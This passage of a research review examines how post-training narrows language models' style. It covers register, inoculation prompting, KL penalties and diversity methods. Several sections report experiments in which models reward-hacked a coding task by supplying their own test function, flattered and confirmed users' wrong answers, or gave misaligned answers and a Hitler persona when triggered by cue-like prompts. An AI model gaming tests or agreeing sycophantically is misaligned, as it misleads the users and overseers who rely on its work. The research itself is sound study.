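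Every model was further from people in every register than one sample of human texts was from another. Up to three human examples in the prompt usually helped only a little. This overall distance grows with both a shift and a loss of range, but some of the individual features point to a loss:

- The models used more ordinary nouns than people did in conversations, stories and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing. Since academic prose is usually heavy with nouns and conversation light, this brings the two closer together.
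- All but one of the models wrote academic introductions that were more narrative than human ones, while some wrote stories that were less narrative. For the models that did both, the gap between stories and papers shrank from both ends.
- Every model's conversations were less involved than real ones.

Other features shifted relative to human writing. Nominalizations and participial clauses, for example, were more common in nearly every case. A few habits appeared in only one register, such as split infinitives in academic writing. This may be why a simple classifier distinguished human from model texts more accurately when trained on one register (92% to 99%) than on all five together (88%). If the models wrote in the same easily recognized style everywhere, pooling the registers should have reduced accuracy less.

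The study also added up the variance of all 67 features within each register. The models generally varied less than people in four of the five registers, but more in conversation. The study doesn't report the distance between registers, although its data would allow that calculation. For now, the results suggest that the models have lost some of their range on some features but still write recognizably different conversations and papers.

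### Narrower news writing

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared base models from 2023 with newer instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, on the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles. They used a detailed computer grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence, and a diversity index from ecology to measure how many different constructions the writers used and how evenly they used them.

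Human news writing was about equally diverse in 2023 and 2025, but the newer models used a narrower range of constructions and types of word than the older ones. Short sentences, with at most 15 words and punctuation marks combined, made up about a third of the human text and 35% to 39% of the older models' text, but only 1% to 4% of the newer models'.

Gude and colleagues suspect that the newer models avoid names, dates and quotations because post-training discourages invented facts, but the study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, some of the lost variety is welcome, because a model given only a headline and three words can't quote a senator without making up the quotation. It would also mean that an evaluation of accuracy had changed the grammar of news writing.

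The prompts differed too. The older models continued a headline and the first three words of the article, while the newer ones were told to write as a professional journalist and produce one paragraph of several sentences. Because the study covers only news, it shows less variety within that one register but can't show whether news has become more like other registers.

### Echoing the other speaker

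People also adapt their grammar to whoever they are talking to. After hearing "I gave you the book", a speaker becomes more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" instead of "you sent the letter to your mother". Linguists call this convergence, which is different from a model's outputs all becoming alike. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (July 2026), Eberstadt measured convergence in eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Each model replaced one speaker in 707 written dialogues, and Eberstadt counted how many of the previous turn's grammatical patterns reappeared in its reply.

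In all eight pairs, the tuned model reused more patterns from the previous turn than the base model did. Tuned replies contained more grammatical structure, so they also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. The higher reuse is therefore not evidence of greater sensitivity to the other speaker. Eberstadt estimates that tuning roughly doubled the odds that a pattern from an unrelated turn would appear in the reply, but raised the odds for the real previous turn only about 1.5 times. Among replies with equally many patterns, the tuned models' odds of reusing one from the previous turn were about 40% lower than the base models'.

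So tuned models seem to adapt less to the grammar of the preceding dialogue, even though their replies share more of it. This fits the idea that tuning makes a model's style less responsive to context. But the dialogues were short exchanges from websites for learners of English, and the models' replies, which Eberstadt took from an earlier study's data, were limited to 40 tokens. The previous turn and the reply also share a topic, which could account for some of the repeated grammar.

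### Why these studies can't single out an evaluation

Several studies found that base models write more like humans than tuned models do, so post-training probably causes much of the shift. But such comparisons can't separate the effects of the different post-training stages and graders. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the cause could be raters' preferences or the choice of training tasks, such as summarization, but say they can't tell which because developers don't publicly document the process.

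Comparisons of base and tuned models also change the prompt. A base model receives only the text to continue, while a tuned model also receives an instruction, and Dentella and colleagues' results show how much a few words can matter. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* avoids this problem by testing only tuned models, so it can't compare them with a base model. It reports that Apertus, tuned on about 4 million examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, tuned on over 10 million, in every register but conversation. The two models differ in so many other ways that this result only hints at an effect of the amount of tuning.

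The studies also tested old models. The newest date from 2025, and the test in which two registers merged used a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Current models may be much better at matching their style to a described situation, or they may have stronger stylistic habits of their own.

A better experiment would use the published training stages of Olmo 3, which researchers have already used to track the loss of variety in answers to the same prompt. They could give each stage the same descriptions of conversations, papers, stories and rhymes, with a few examples so that the base model could follow them, and calculate the distance between registers on each of Biber's dimensions. This would show whether the range narrowed, and at which stage. To find out whether a particular evaluation was responsible, they would then have to repeat that stage without the reward from that evaluation.

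## Trials of tying a trait to its context

Suppose a company wants to keep headings in its model's medical answers but out of everything else. It can reward headings only when the question is medical, name the context in the training prompt so that the model can link the habit to that context, or penalize the model for changing how it writes elsewhere. Researchers have tried versions of each, mostly on small models and mostly with misconduct rather than layout. The penalty has worked best so far.

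### Graders that take the context into account

Restricting a reward to one context doesn't always confine the trait to that context. OpenAI limited its goblin reward to the Nerdy personality, but goblins also became more common in responses without that personality. Similarly, a grader that rewards headings only in certain contexts doesn't penalize them in a rhyme, so they can still appear there.

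A conditional grader scores every kind of request, each by its own standard. One version uses a separate rubric for each prompt, like the medical rubrics described earlier. The rubric for the nephew's birthday rhyme could require four lines with nothing before or after them. Another version gives the reward model the system prompt as well as the question and answer, so that it can score headings higher for a clinic's website and plain sentences higher for a greeting-card shop.

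In the earlier toy model, medical training doubled the share of letters in the detailed register, from 20% to 40%, because nobody graded the letters. If the grader also scored letters and gave detailed ones a disadvantage of 1, the ideal share would fall to about 3%. The model could reach that share because each context has its own adjustable number. But somebody has to think of the contexts. A developer may write rubrics for rhymes, letters and recipes but none for wedding toasts. And if a rubric doesn't mention layout, a model judge may favor markdown.

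An older approach gives the label to the model instead of the grader. In SteerLM, a 2023 method from Nvidia researchers, one model rated training answers for attributes such as quality and humor, and another learned to write answers that matched given ratings. A user could then raise or lower the humor rating. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that conditional methods generally need labels that separate wanted outputs from unwanted ones. Their own technique needs only a sentence describing the unwanted trait.

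### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves that request out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran the test most relevant to style. They rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary chat. When every training example instead began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered ordinary chat in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. The Spanish prompt also reduced GPT-4.1's use of capitals, though it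 did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model.

Tan and colleagues favor the explanation mentioned earlier, that the request leaves the model with less to learn. The toy model illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose training raises the rate of headings in medical answers from 20% to 97%, a rise of 4.86 in log-odds. If half of that log-odds rise is shared, the rate in letters goes from 20% to 74%. If the training prompt instead asks for headings, and the model already complies 95% of the time, reaching 97% takes a log-odds rise of only 0.53, and the rate in letters rises to 25%.

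But without the request, only about 30% of medical answers would have headings. Inoculation prompting keeps a model from learning a trait in general, even where the company wants it. To keep its headings, the company would have to leave the request in the clinic's system prompt. That could work well for a clinic, but it wouldn't help a general chatbot, which has to tell from the user's own words whether headings belong.

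Wichers and colleagues happened to separate a model's habit of praising users from its habit of agreeing with them. They trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposed the right answer to an arithmetic problem and the assistant praised the user and confirmed the answer. Because the user was always right, the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Most training prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced this sycophancy. Prompts that asked for praise reduced the praise, but mostly left the sycophancy unchanged or made it worse. So a training prompt seems to inoculate the model against roughly the behavior it names, and a company could perhaps make its model gush less without changing how readily it agrees.

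The prompt's wording matters. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Developers can screen prompts in advance, because those that bring out a trait more strongly before training also tend to inoculate better against it. The correlation was at least 0.57 in four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, and reached 0.90 in one.

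Developers also have to know the trait in advance to inoculate against it. Someone who had read the Nerdy reward might have anticipated playfulness, but would have been unlikely to anticipate mentions of goblins.

### How inoculated traits come back

The effect may not always come from the content of the request. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven setups and argue that researchers can misread such results when the training prompts differ from the test prompts. Any sentence that appears in every training example can become a cue, and the model then shows what it learned mainly when that sentence is present. In some setups, an irrelevant fact or persona in the prompt also suppressed a trait. Rewording the request in thousands of ways weakened the cue and brought back the wanted trait, but often the unwanted one too. Unrelated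 prompts were much less effective in both original papers, so the cue's share of the effect evidently varies a lot.

If the model has only tied the trait to a cue, similar cues may bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompts.

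In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the model rarely or never identified itself as Hitler when it had no system prompt. With the system prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the trained models identified themselves as Hitler in 90% of answers and others never did. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could bring the persona back. When the researchers trained with a different inoculation prompt, only close variants of it brought the persona back, so we can't say in general how similar a prompt must be to have this effect.

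*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts tend to bring back more of the behavior when they produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculation context. This closeness predicted the prompts' strength better than comparisons of the text alone. Zhao and colleagues used a similar measure, persona distance, to predict spread. A prompt's meaning is a poor predictor of its effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehavior to an invented token, and prompts that negated the inoculation prompt often still brought the misbehavior out.

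Some of this would be welcome when the trait is a matter of style. A clinic, for example, wants its headings to return when its system prompt asks for them. But if a bakery's system prompt happens to have the same form, the headings could also return in its rhymes, and the company would miss them if it had tested rhymes only without a system prompt.

These failures may be milder in RL, where the model learns from its own answers. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, prompts similar or opposite to that one no longer caused misalignment. The exact training prompt still caused it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025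 report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at a commercial developer, which said that inoculation cut the broad misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production RL.

### Ordinary answers from other contexts

A developer can also show the model where a trait doesn't belong. Dubiński and colleagues did this with a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and no other dish did. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

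The paper rightly presents this as a hidden danger, but the result is also one of the few demonstrations that a model can tie a trait to a subject without a label in the system prompt. The boundary is loose, since a fishing trip has little to do with a recipe. Still, a company that wanted headings in medical answers would probably be satisfied even if they occasionally appeared in chat about hospitals.

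Fairly few ordinary examples may be enough to tie a trait to its context. When GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, it gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combine ordinary examples with inoculation. They assume that most training answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, but that 5% are clean, showing only the wanted one. Their method repeats the clean answers until they make up a quarter of the training data and places them under varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other answers get the inoculation prompt. Two of the six setups concerned form. One taught French but not capitals, and the other taught statements of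 confidence but not a poetic style.

They then looked for the unwanted trait under six families of prompts that didn't ask for it. It appeared less than after ordinary inoculation in all six setups, and the models on average kept more of the wanted trait. The unwanted trait still appeared more than in models trained entirely on clean answers.

At least for the poetic style, placing the clean answers under varied prompts caused less leakage than placing them all under a single prompt. The single prompt, the usual one about a helpful assistant, made the style leak more than ordinary inoculation did. Mistakenly treating a mixed answer as clean increased the leakage substantially, while treating a clean answer as mixed made little difference, so it is safer to leave doubtful answers out of the clean set.

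Another method repairs the model after inoculation. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting*, Gautam and Shah use consistency training, which generally teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it would without the cue. They report that this reduces, with few resources, the misalignment that remains after inoculation.

### Correct answers under many personas

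Rewards for correct answers can affect a model's manner too, even though the checker ignores it. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, describe such a reward as a filter on styles. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In their simplified account, ideal training changes how often a model uses a style s on a problem x as follows:

new share of s ∝ old share of s × [1 + (exp(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

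where μ(s, x) is the reference model's chance of solving the problem when it writes in that style. Take a textbook style that succeeds 60% of the time and a kindergartener's voice that succeeds 30% of the time, each with a share of one half. With β at 0.5, the bracket is about 4.83 for the textbook style and 2.92 for the kindergartener, whose share falls to 38%. However small β becomes, that share can't fall below a third, because the ratio of the brackets approaches 60 to 30. On a single problem, then, the ideal filter removes a style only if it almost never leads to a correct answer. A bigger loss would have to come from somewhere else, such as shared parameters.

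PerMix-RLVR keeps the reward and adds a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt of each training problem. Oh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way on school mathematics. They then tested it on harder problems under 16 new personas, and on PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark that scores how well a model stays in character on a five-point scale:

| Training | Mean accuracy | Worst persona's accuracy ÷ best persona's | Staying in character |
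|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| RL on correct answers | 46.8% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| RL on correct answers, many personas | 47.1% | 0.818 | 3.41 |
| SFT on standard solutions, many personas | 34.2% | 0.880 | 2.88 |

RL without personas made the model slightly worse at staying in character, and adding personas more than reversed the decline without reducing accuracy. Steady accuracy is a poor sign of flexibility, as the last row shows. Those examples used the same textbook voice for every persona, so the model presumably learned to disregard the persona. When Oh and colleagues rewrote the solutions to suit each persona, the score for staying in character rose to 3.31, but accuracy became much less steady.

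The method's advantage is less consistent in programming. On medium-difficulty problems, accuracy varied more between personas with PerMix-RLVR than with ordinary RLVR (ratios of 0.355 and 0.400), though both solved only about 2% of them. A system prompt told the model which persona to adopt, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen when someone asks for a rhyme without such a prompt. Still, the results suggest that a reward that ignores style narrows a model's range less when the training prompts call for many styles.

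### Penalizing change elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues tested the most direct remedy, which they call persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty for any change in how the model responds by default. For SFT the quantity to minimize, averaged over the examples, is

−log f(y | s_train, x) + KL( f₀(· | s_default, x) ‖ f(· | s_default, x) )

Here f is the model in training, f₀ is a frozen copy from before training, s_train is the training prompt, and s_default is the default context, which has no added system prompt. The first term trains the model to give answer y to request x under the training prompt. The second term is zero when the model responds in the default context exactly as f₀ does.

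They applied it to a hard case, in which the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant" and habits had spread widely. The table gives each habit's rate under the training prompt and its average rate under others:

| Model and habit | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
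| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

The penalty covered only the default context, yet the habits also became much rarer under prompts it never touched, such as one for a noir detective. Restraint apparently spreads through the same shared parts of the model as the habit does. In terms of the toy model, the penalty holds the shared number down and leaves the habit to the number specific to the training prompt. (The other prompts for the goblin test included one that forbids goblins, so the averages are probably a little lower than a user would see under ordinary prompts.)

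A developer can get nearly the same result without computing a KL term. Zhao and colleagues sampled the original model's default answers and mixed them into the training data. Goblins then appeared in 62.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers under the training prompt and 4.0% elsewhere.

The penalty also made arbitrary labels much better at confining bad financial advice, which they had done poorly without it. With a session number as the label, misaligned answers under other prompts fell from 48.8% to 3.3%. Across the four labels, narrowness rose to between 56.6 and 65.4 points. A label that has almost no effect alone can therefore work well when a penalty preserves the model's default behavior.

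### The comparison in reinforcement learning

For RL, Zhao and colleagues reversed the KL term:

RL loss under s_train + w · KL( f(· | s_default, x) ‖ f₀(· | s_default, x) )

They computed this term on answers that the current model writes by default, so it mainly penalizes new behavior that the original model would rarely have produced. The weight w was 0.05. They used the coding task described earlier, in which the model could cheat by supplying its own test function, and compared the method with an ordinary KL penalty under the training prompt and with a prompt that described the loophole and permitted its use. Each model then faced four system prompts:

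| Training | Accuracy, average of four prompts | Cheating, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| RL | 44.0% | 41.8% to 54.7% |
| RL, ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| RL, inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 23.3% to 45.1% |
| RL, persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0% to 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty stopped the cheating but also most of the useful learning, because it penalizes every change under the prompt where the model is supposed to improve. The new penalty does not restrict changes under that prompt. Its advantage of about four points in accuracy is only suggestive, since repeated runs often differed by several points. Zhao and colleagues give results for the ordinary penalty at only one weight, and a smaller weight might have preserved more of the gain. They tried four weights for their own method. All four nearly eliminated cheating under these prompts, but the larger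 ones reduced accuracy.

This is an impressive result against cheating, but cheating disappeared under the training prompt too, so it doesn't show that RL can confine a wanted habit to one context. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty made the exploit so rare that RL seldom had a chance to reinforce it, whereas SFT demonstrates a habit in every example. Headings that a company wants in its medical answers could disappear in the same way. The evidence for confining a wanted habit comes only from SFT, while many behavioral evaluations influence models through RL.

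A penalty on change can also block traits that should spread. Riché and colleagues compared methods in nine setups where a model should learn a wanted trait in general, such as answering in French, without learning an unwanted one, such as sycophancy. KL regularization on neutral conversations, a penalty of this kind, did worst overall among the four existing methods. Their own method first trains a small set of extra weights on the unwanted trait, attaches them during the main training, and removes them afterwards. On average it offered a better trade-off, although the uncertainty was large. A company that wants honesty, but not the use of headings, to spread beyond its health conversations needs a method this selective, because a plain penalty limits the spread of both.

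Like Zhao and colleagues' experiments on spread, these trials are limited by their use of small models and fixed system prompts. But the penalty doesn't require a system prompt, so a developer could compute it on requests for rhymes, letters and jokes while rewarding headings in medical answers. Nobody seems to have published that experiment.

### Relying less on narrow rules

Some developers are instead giving their models fewer narrow rules to learn. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles it had used to train its Claude models with a constitution that explains the reasons for the behavior it wants. The company kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It concedes that rules are easier to test, but a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. The constitution also says that training a model on even a narrow behavior can broadly affect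 its sense of who it is, much as the persona selection model would predict. If so, a rule that every medical answer must end with a caveat could make the model's character more defensive as well as adding caveats.

OpenAI moved in a similar direction with its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec, which removed much of the detailed style guidance. An earlier version had a section on default formatting and delivery, which OpenAI illustrated with neat bullet points and concise code snippets.

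Both changes might help a model adapt its style to the context, but Anthropic's announcement reports no test of style, and there seems to be no published test of how OpenAI's revision affected its models' writing. Removing a rule about style also leaves the grader in place. Claude uses the constitution to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later models on those rankings. In Soumik's tests of model judges, Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown. If a newer Claude has the same preference and the constitution doesn't correct it, responses with headings could keep ranking higher even without a rule that favors them.

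## Trials of keeping outputs varied

Other remedies try to keep a model's answers varied in general, rather than limit a particular habit to the contexts it suits. Some restore most of the variety in ideas that post-training removes. Few researchers have checked whether these remedies also vary style. Varied style isn't enough either, because a model that chose its register at random would still put headings on some birthday rhymes.

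### Choosing the content before writing

Larger base models write more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models write less varied ones. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues found this pattern in two model families, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as location and genre. They measured variety as the average entropy of these words, which rises when more different words appear and when they appear more evenly.

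A likely reason is that larger models fit their SFT data more closely, including its narrow range of content. Models that predicted the SFT data better did write less varied stories, and adding SFT examples reduced the variety further.

The remedy that Springer and colleagues propose, annotation-anchored training, treats an answer as the result of two choices, what to say and how to say it:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z)

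Here x is the request, y is the answer and z is a short description of the answer's content. R is the probability of choosing that content, Q is the probability of writing this answer once the model has chosen it, and the sum runs over every possible z. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q. The new method tries to change only Q and keep the R that the model learned in pretraining. It has three steps:

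1. **Pretraining.** An existing language model tags each passage of the training text with its topic, location, people and so on. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the passage, so it also learns which tags tend to follow a given context.
2. **SFT.** Tags for each example answer go between the request and the answer. Training ignores the model's errors in predicting the tags, so the model learns how to write an answer that fits them, but not which ones to choose.
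3. **Use.** The model writes its own tags for a new request and then an answer to match.

For one fairy tale, the model drew the tags "LOCATION:Baghdad" and "ENTITY:Mir Hussein" and wrote about a young woman named Amira. A model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning wrote about a girl named Alice with a heart "as vast as the ocean".

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes to test the method. The table gives the entropy of their stories:

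| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 |

In the largest model, ordinary SFT reduced entropy by 1.68 points and the new method reduced it by 0.26, which is about six times less. That was the best of the three results. The loss was 3.7 times smaller than with SFT in the smallest model and 2.3 times smaller in the middle one. Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks was almost the same with either method (62.3% and 62.4% for the largest model).

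The variety depends on the tags. When the largest model answered without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01, barely above that of ordinary SFT. The method also worked much less well on models pretrained without tags, so a developer can't simply add it to an existing model. Tagging the pretraining text took about three days on eight GPUs, longer than the two days it took to pretrain the largest model. However, the same tags can be reused for models of any size.

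Topic tags probably wouldn't protect register, because anything the tags leave out belongs to Q, which SFT can change. If the example answers have headings regardless of topic, the model will learn to add headings to a story whether it is set in Baghdad or Ohio.

Tags for register might do better. Springer and colleagues describe their tags as covering meaning rather than form, although their tagging instructions listed "style" and "language" among the possible kinds of tag. A developer could go further and tag passages as nursery rhymes, clinical leaflets or letters to a friend. The model would still need SFT answers in each of these registers to learn how to be helpful in them. Springer and colleagues report no measure of style, so it is unclear whether their style tags made any difference.

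### Preferring rare answers

Developers who can't repeat pretraining can instead change what preference optimization rewards. When they build DPO pairs from scored samples, they usually prefer the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO formula but chooses the pairs differently. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and puts those near the top of the score range in one group and those near the bottom in another. A setting, ρ, determines the width of each group as a share of the range. DivPO then prefers the rarest answer in the top group over the most common answer in the bottom group. One measure of rarity is the probability the model assigns to an answer, with lower probability meaning rarer.

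Suppose a model writes six kinds of birthday rhyme, with these invented scores:

| Rhyme about | Score | How often the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A dragon | 10 | 30% |
| A cake | 9 | 22% |
| A submarine | 7.5 | 3% |
| A balloon | 5 | 18% |
| A party hat | 2 | 25% |
| A tax return | 0 | 2% |

The usual pair would favor the dragon over the tax return, which would make the most common rhyme even more common. With ρ at 30%, the top group is the rhymes scoring 7 or higher and the bottom group is those scoring 3 or lower, so DivPO picks the submarine over the party hat. The model learns to write a good but unusual rhyme more often, though it scores 2.5 points lower than the dragon.

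Lanchantin and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to list five words for a story with a given title. With ρ at 30%, the lists were 74.6% more varied than after DPO, and their reward scores were 6.4% lower. They then had the original Llama model write a paragraph-long story from each list:

| Model that chose the words | Distinct words in the stories | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
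| Original Llama | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

The drop from 0.1638 to 0.1600 is larger than DPO's entire gain over the original model. With ρ at 10%, DivPO kept about half of that gain, but the stories had fewer distinct words than the original model's. No reported setting improved on the original model in both columns, although DivPO had done so for the word lists. Because the original Llama wrote every story, the experiment can't show whether DivPO would vary a model's prose style.

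A newer method uses RL and lets the developer switch the variety on and off. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), six copies of a request go to the same model, each with a system prompt such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a reward for quality plus a bonus for being different:

bonus = λ · (1 − similarity to the closest other answer) / 2

The similarity is the cosine between embeddings, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus compares each answer with its closest neighbor because, with average similarity, one eccentric answer would raise the bonus for five identical ones. An answer gets the bonus only if its quality passes a threshold, which is based on five answers from the original model and starts from the lowest of their scores. Separate penalties cover excess length, odd formatting and replies in the wrong language, since a model could use any of these to look varied.

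When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, up from about 18 before training. On requests from the "Artificial Hivemind" collection that it hadn't trained on, its embedding diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best DivPO model. Its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks was 7.0 points higher than the DivPO model's.

Leaving out the role number is meant to restore the model's standard behavior, which is useful for factual questions. But a user who sends an ordinary request then also gets the default persona and its habits. Even with role numbers, the bonus depends on embeddings of meaning, which seem to capture little of a model's style. Six condolence notes with the same three headings could still earn a large bonus because they describe different memories of the deceased.

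### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedies change only the prompt. A model's most typical joke about coffee is a cliché, but even a typical list of five jokes contains five different ones. Zhang and colleagues use this in verbalized sampling, which asks the model for five responses and a probability for each. The prompt can also ask for responses whose probability is below some threshold, such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold makes the answers more unusual.

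They argue that post-training pulls a model toward the most typical response to each prompt, but that when a prompt asks for a distribution, the most typical response is something like the distribution the model saw in pretraining. They tested this with the names of US states. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus. When asked for one state at a time, the model mostly named a few, such as California and Texas.

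Verbalized sampling can make a model's stories much more varied. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model prompted in the usual way wrote three stories in which a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, its three stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

People also rated the answers as more varied. The scale runs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

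| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list, while for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more. They may not matter for simple factual lists. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for many answers, or slightly worse. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% when it also gave probabilities, although a small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities.

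Asking for several answers in one reply can lower their quality, especially in smaller models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from this method as smaller ones, which is encouraging because larger tuned models seem to lose more variety.

### Whether prompts can repair the loss

Schaeffer and colleagues tried the even simpler method of rewording the prompt. They gave their 15 models five rewordings of the request for a metaphor about time and each of their eleven other topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to work out which metaphor most models would choose and then avoid it.

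The rewordings made the embeddings much more varied. With the poet prompt, the effective rank of all the models' answers together (roughly, the number of independent directions in which their embeddings vary) rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Within a single model, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The gain in ideas was smaller. A language model sorted the answers by their main idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could sort. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of answers the model couldn't sort roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may contain new ideas that were hard to label, or old ideas described more strangely. Schaeffer and colleagues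 did not measure the quality of the metaphors.

This result seems to contradict Karouzos and colleagues, who conclude from their study of Olmo 3 that changes at inference (when the model answers) can't fix the loss of diversity on their own. But they tested only one such change, suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning, and never asked the model for varied answers.

The two studies also use different comparisons to measure success. Karouzos and colleagues compare a trained model with its own base model, using the same prompts for both, on tasks from arithmetic to stories. Schaeffer and colleagues compare a trained model with itself under a plainer prompt, and only on metaphors. Their commercial models have no public base versions, so nobody can tell how much of the original variety the poet prompt recovered. A model could triple its score under a new prompt and still be far below its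 base model.

A test of both claims would use a diversity prompt and compare the results with a base model's. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test on Tulu 3, an open family of models built on a Llama base. On poems, the base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model kept 23.8% of that diversity when asked for one poem at a time and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Springer and colleagues found that asking for up to 32 varied stories at once narrowed the diversity gap between tuned and base models but didn't close it. Prompts can therefore recover much of the lost variety in creative writing, and the conclusion from Olmo 3 holds only if it refers to full recovery.

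### Varied assistant styles in the training data

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) changes style directly, unlike the other remedies. It mainly rewrote the users' side of about 1.2 million conversations so that the requests sound as if they come from many kinds of people, then regenerated the assistant's replies. As a pilot, it also defined 12 assistant styles, such as compact expert prose, headed sections with numbered steps, and a gentle manner for stressful topics.

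To see what survived fine-tuning, they trained two models on three versions of the same 100,000 conversations. The users' messages were identical, but the model that wrote the replies had different instructions. They then took 300 new requests, had each one rewritten in the voices of 12 users, and measured how much the 12 replies differed in style, using embeddings designed to ignore content:

| What the reply writer saw besides the conversation | Style variety (Llama / Apertus) | Replies with headings (Llama / Apertus) |
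|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.187 / 0.185 | 71.5% / 75.1% |
| A description of the user | 0.293 / 0.380 | 12.9% / 10.2% |
| A description of the user and an assistant style | 0.313 / 0.275 | 8.2% / 7.4% |

Giving the reply writer a description of the user removed most of the headings from the trained models' answers and made their style more varied. This is good evidence that SFT data can pass on a uniform layout to a model and that a developer can prevent this by varying the replies.

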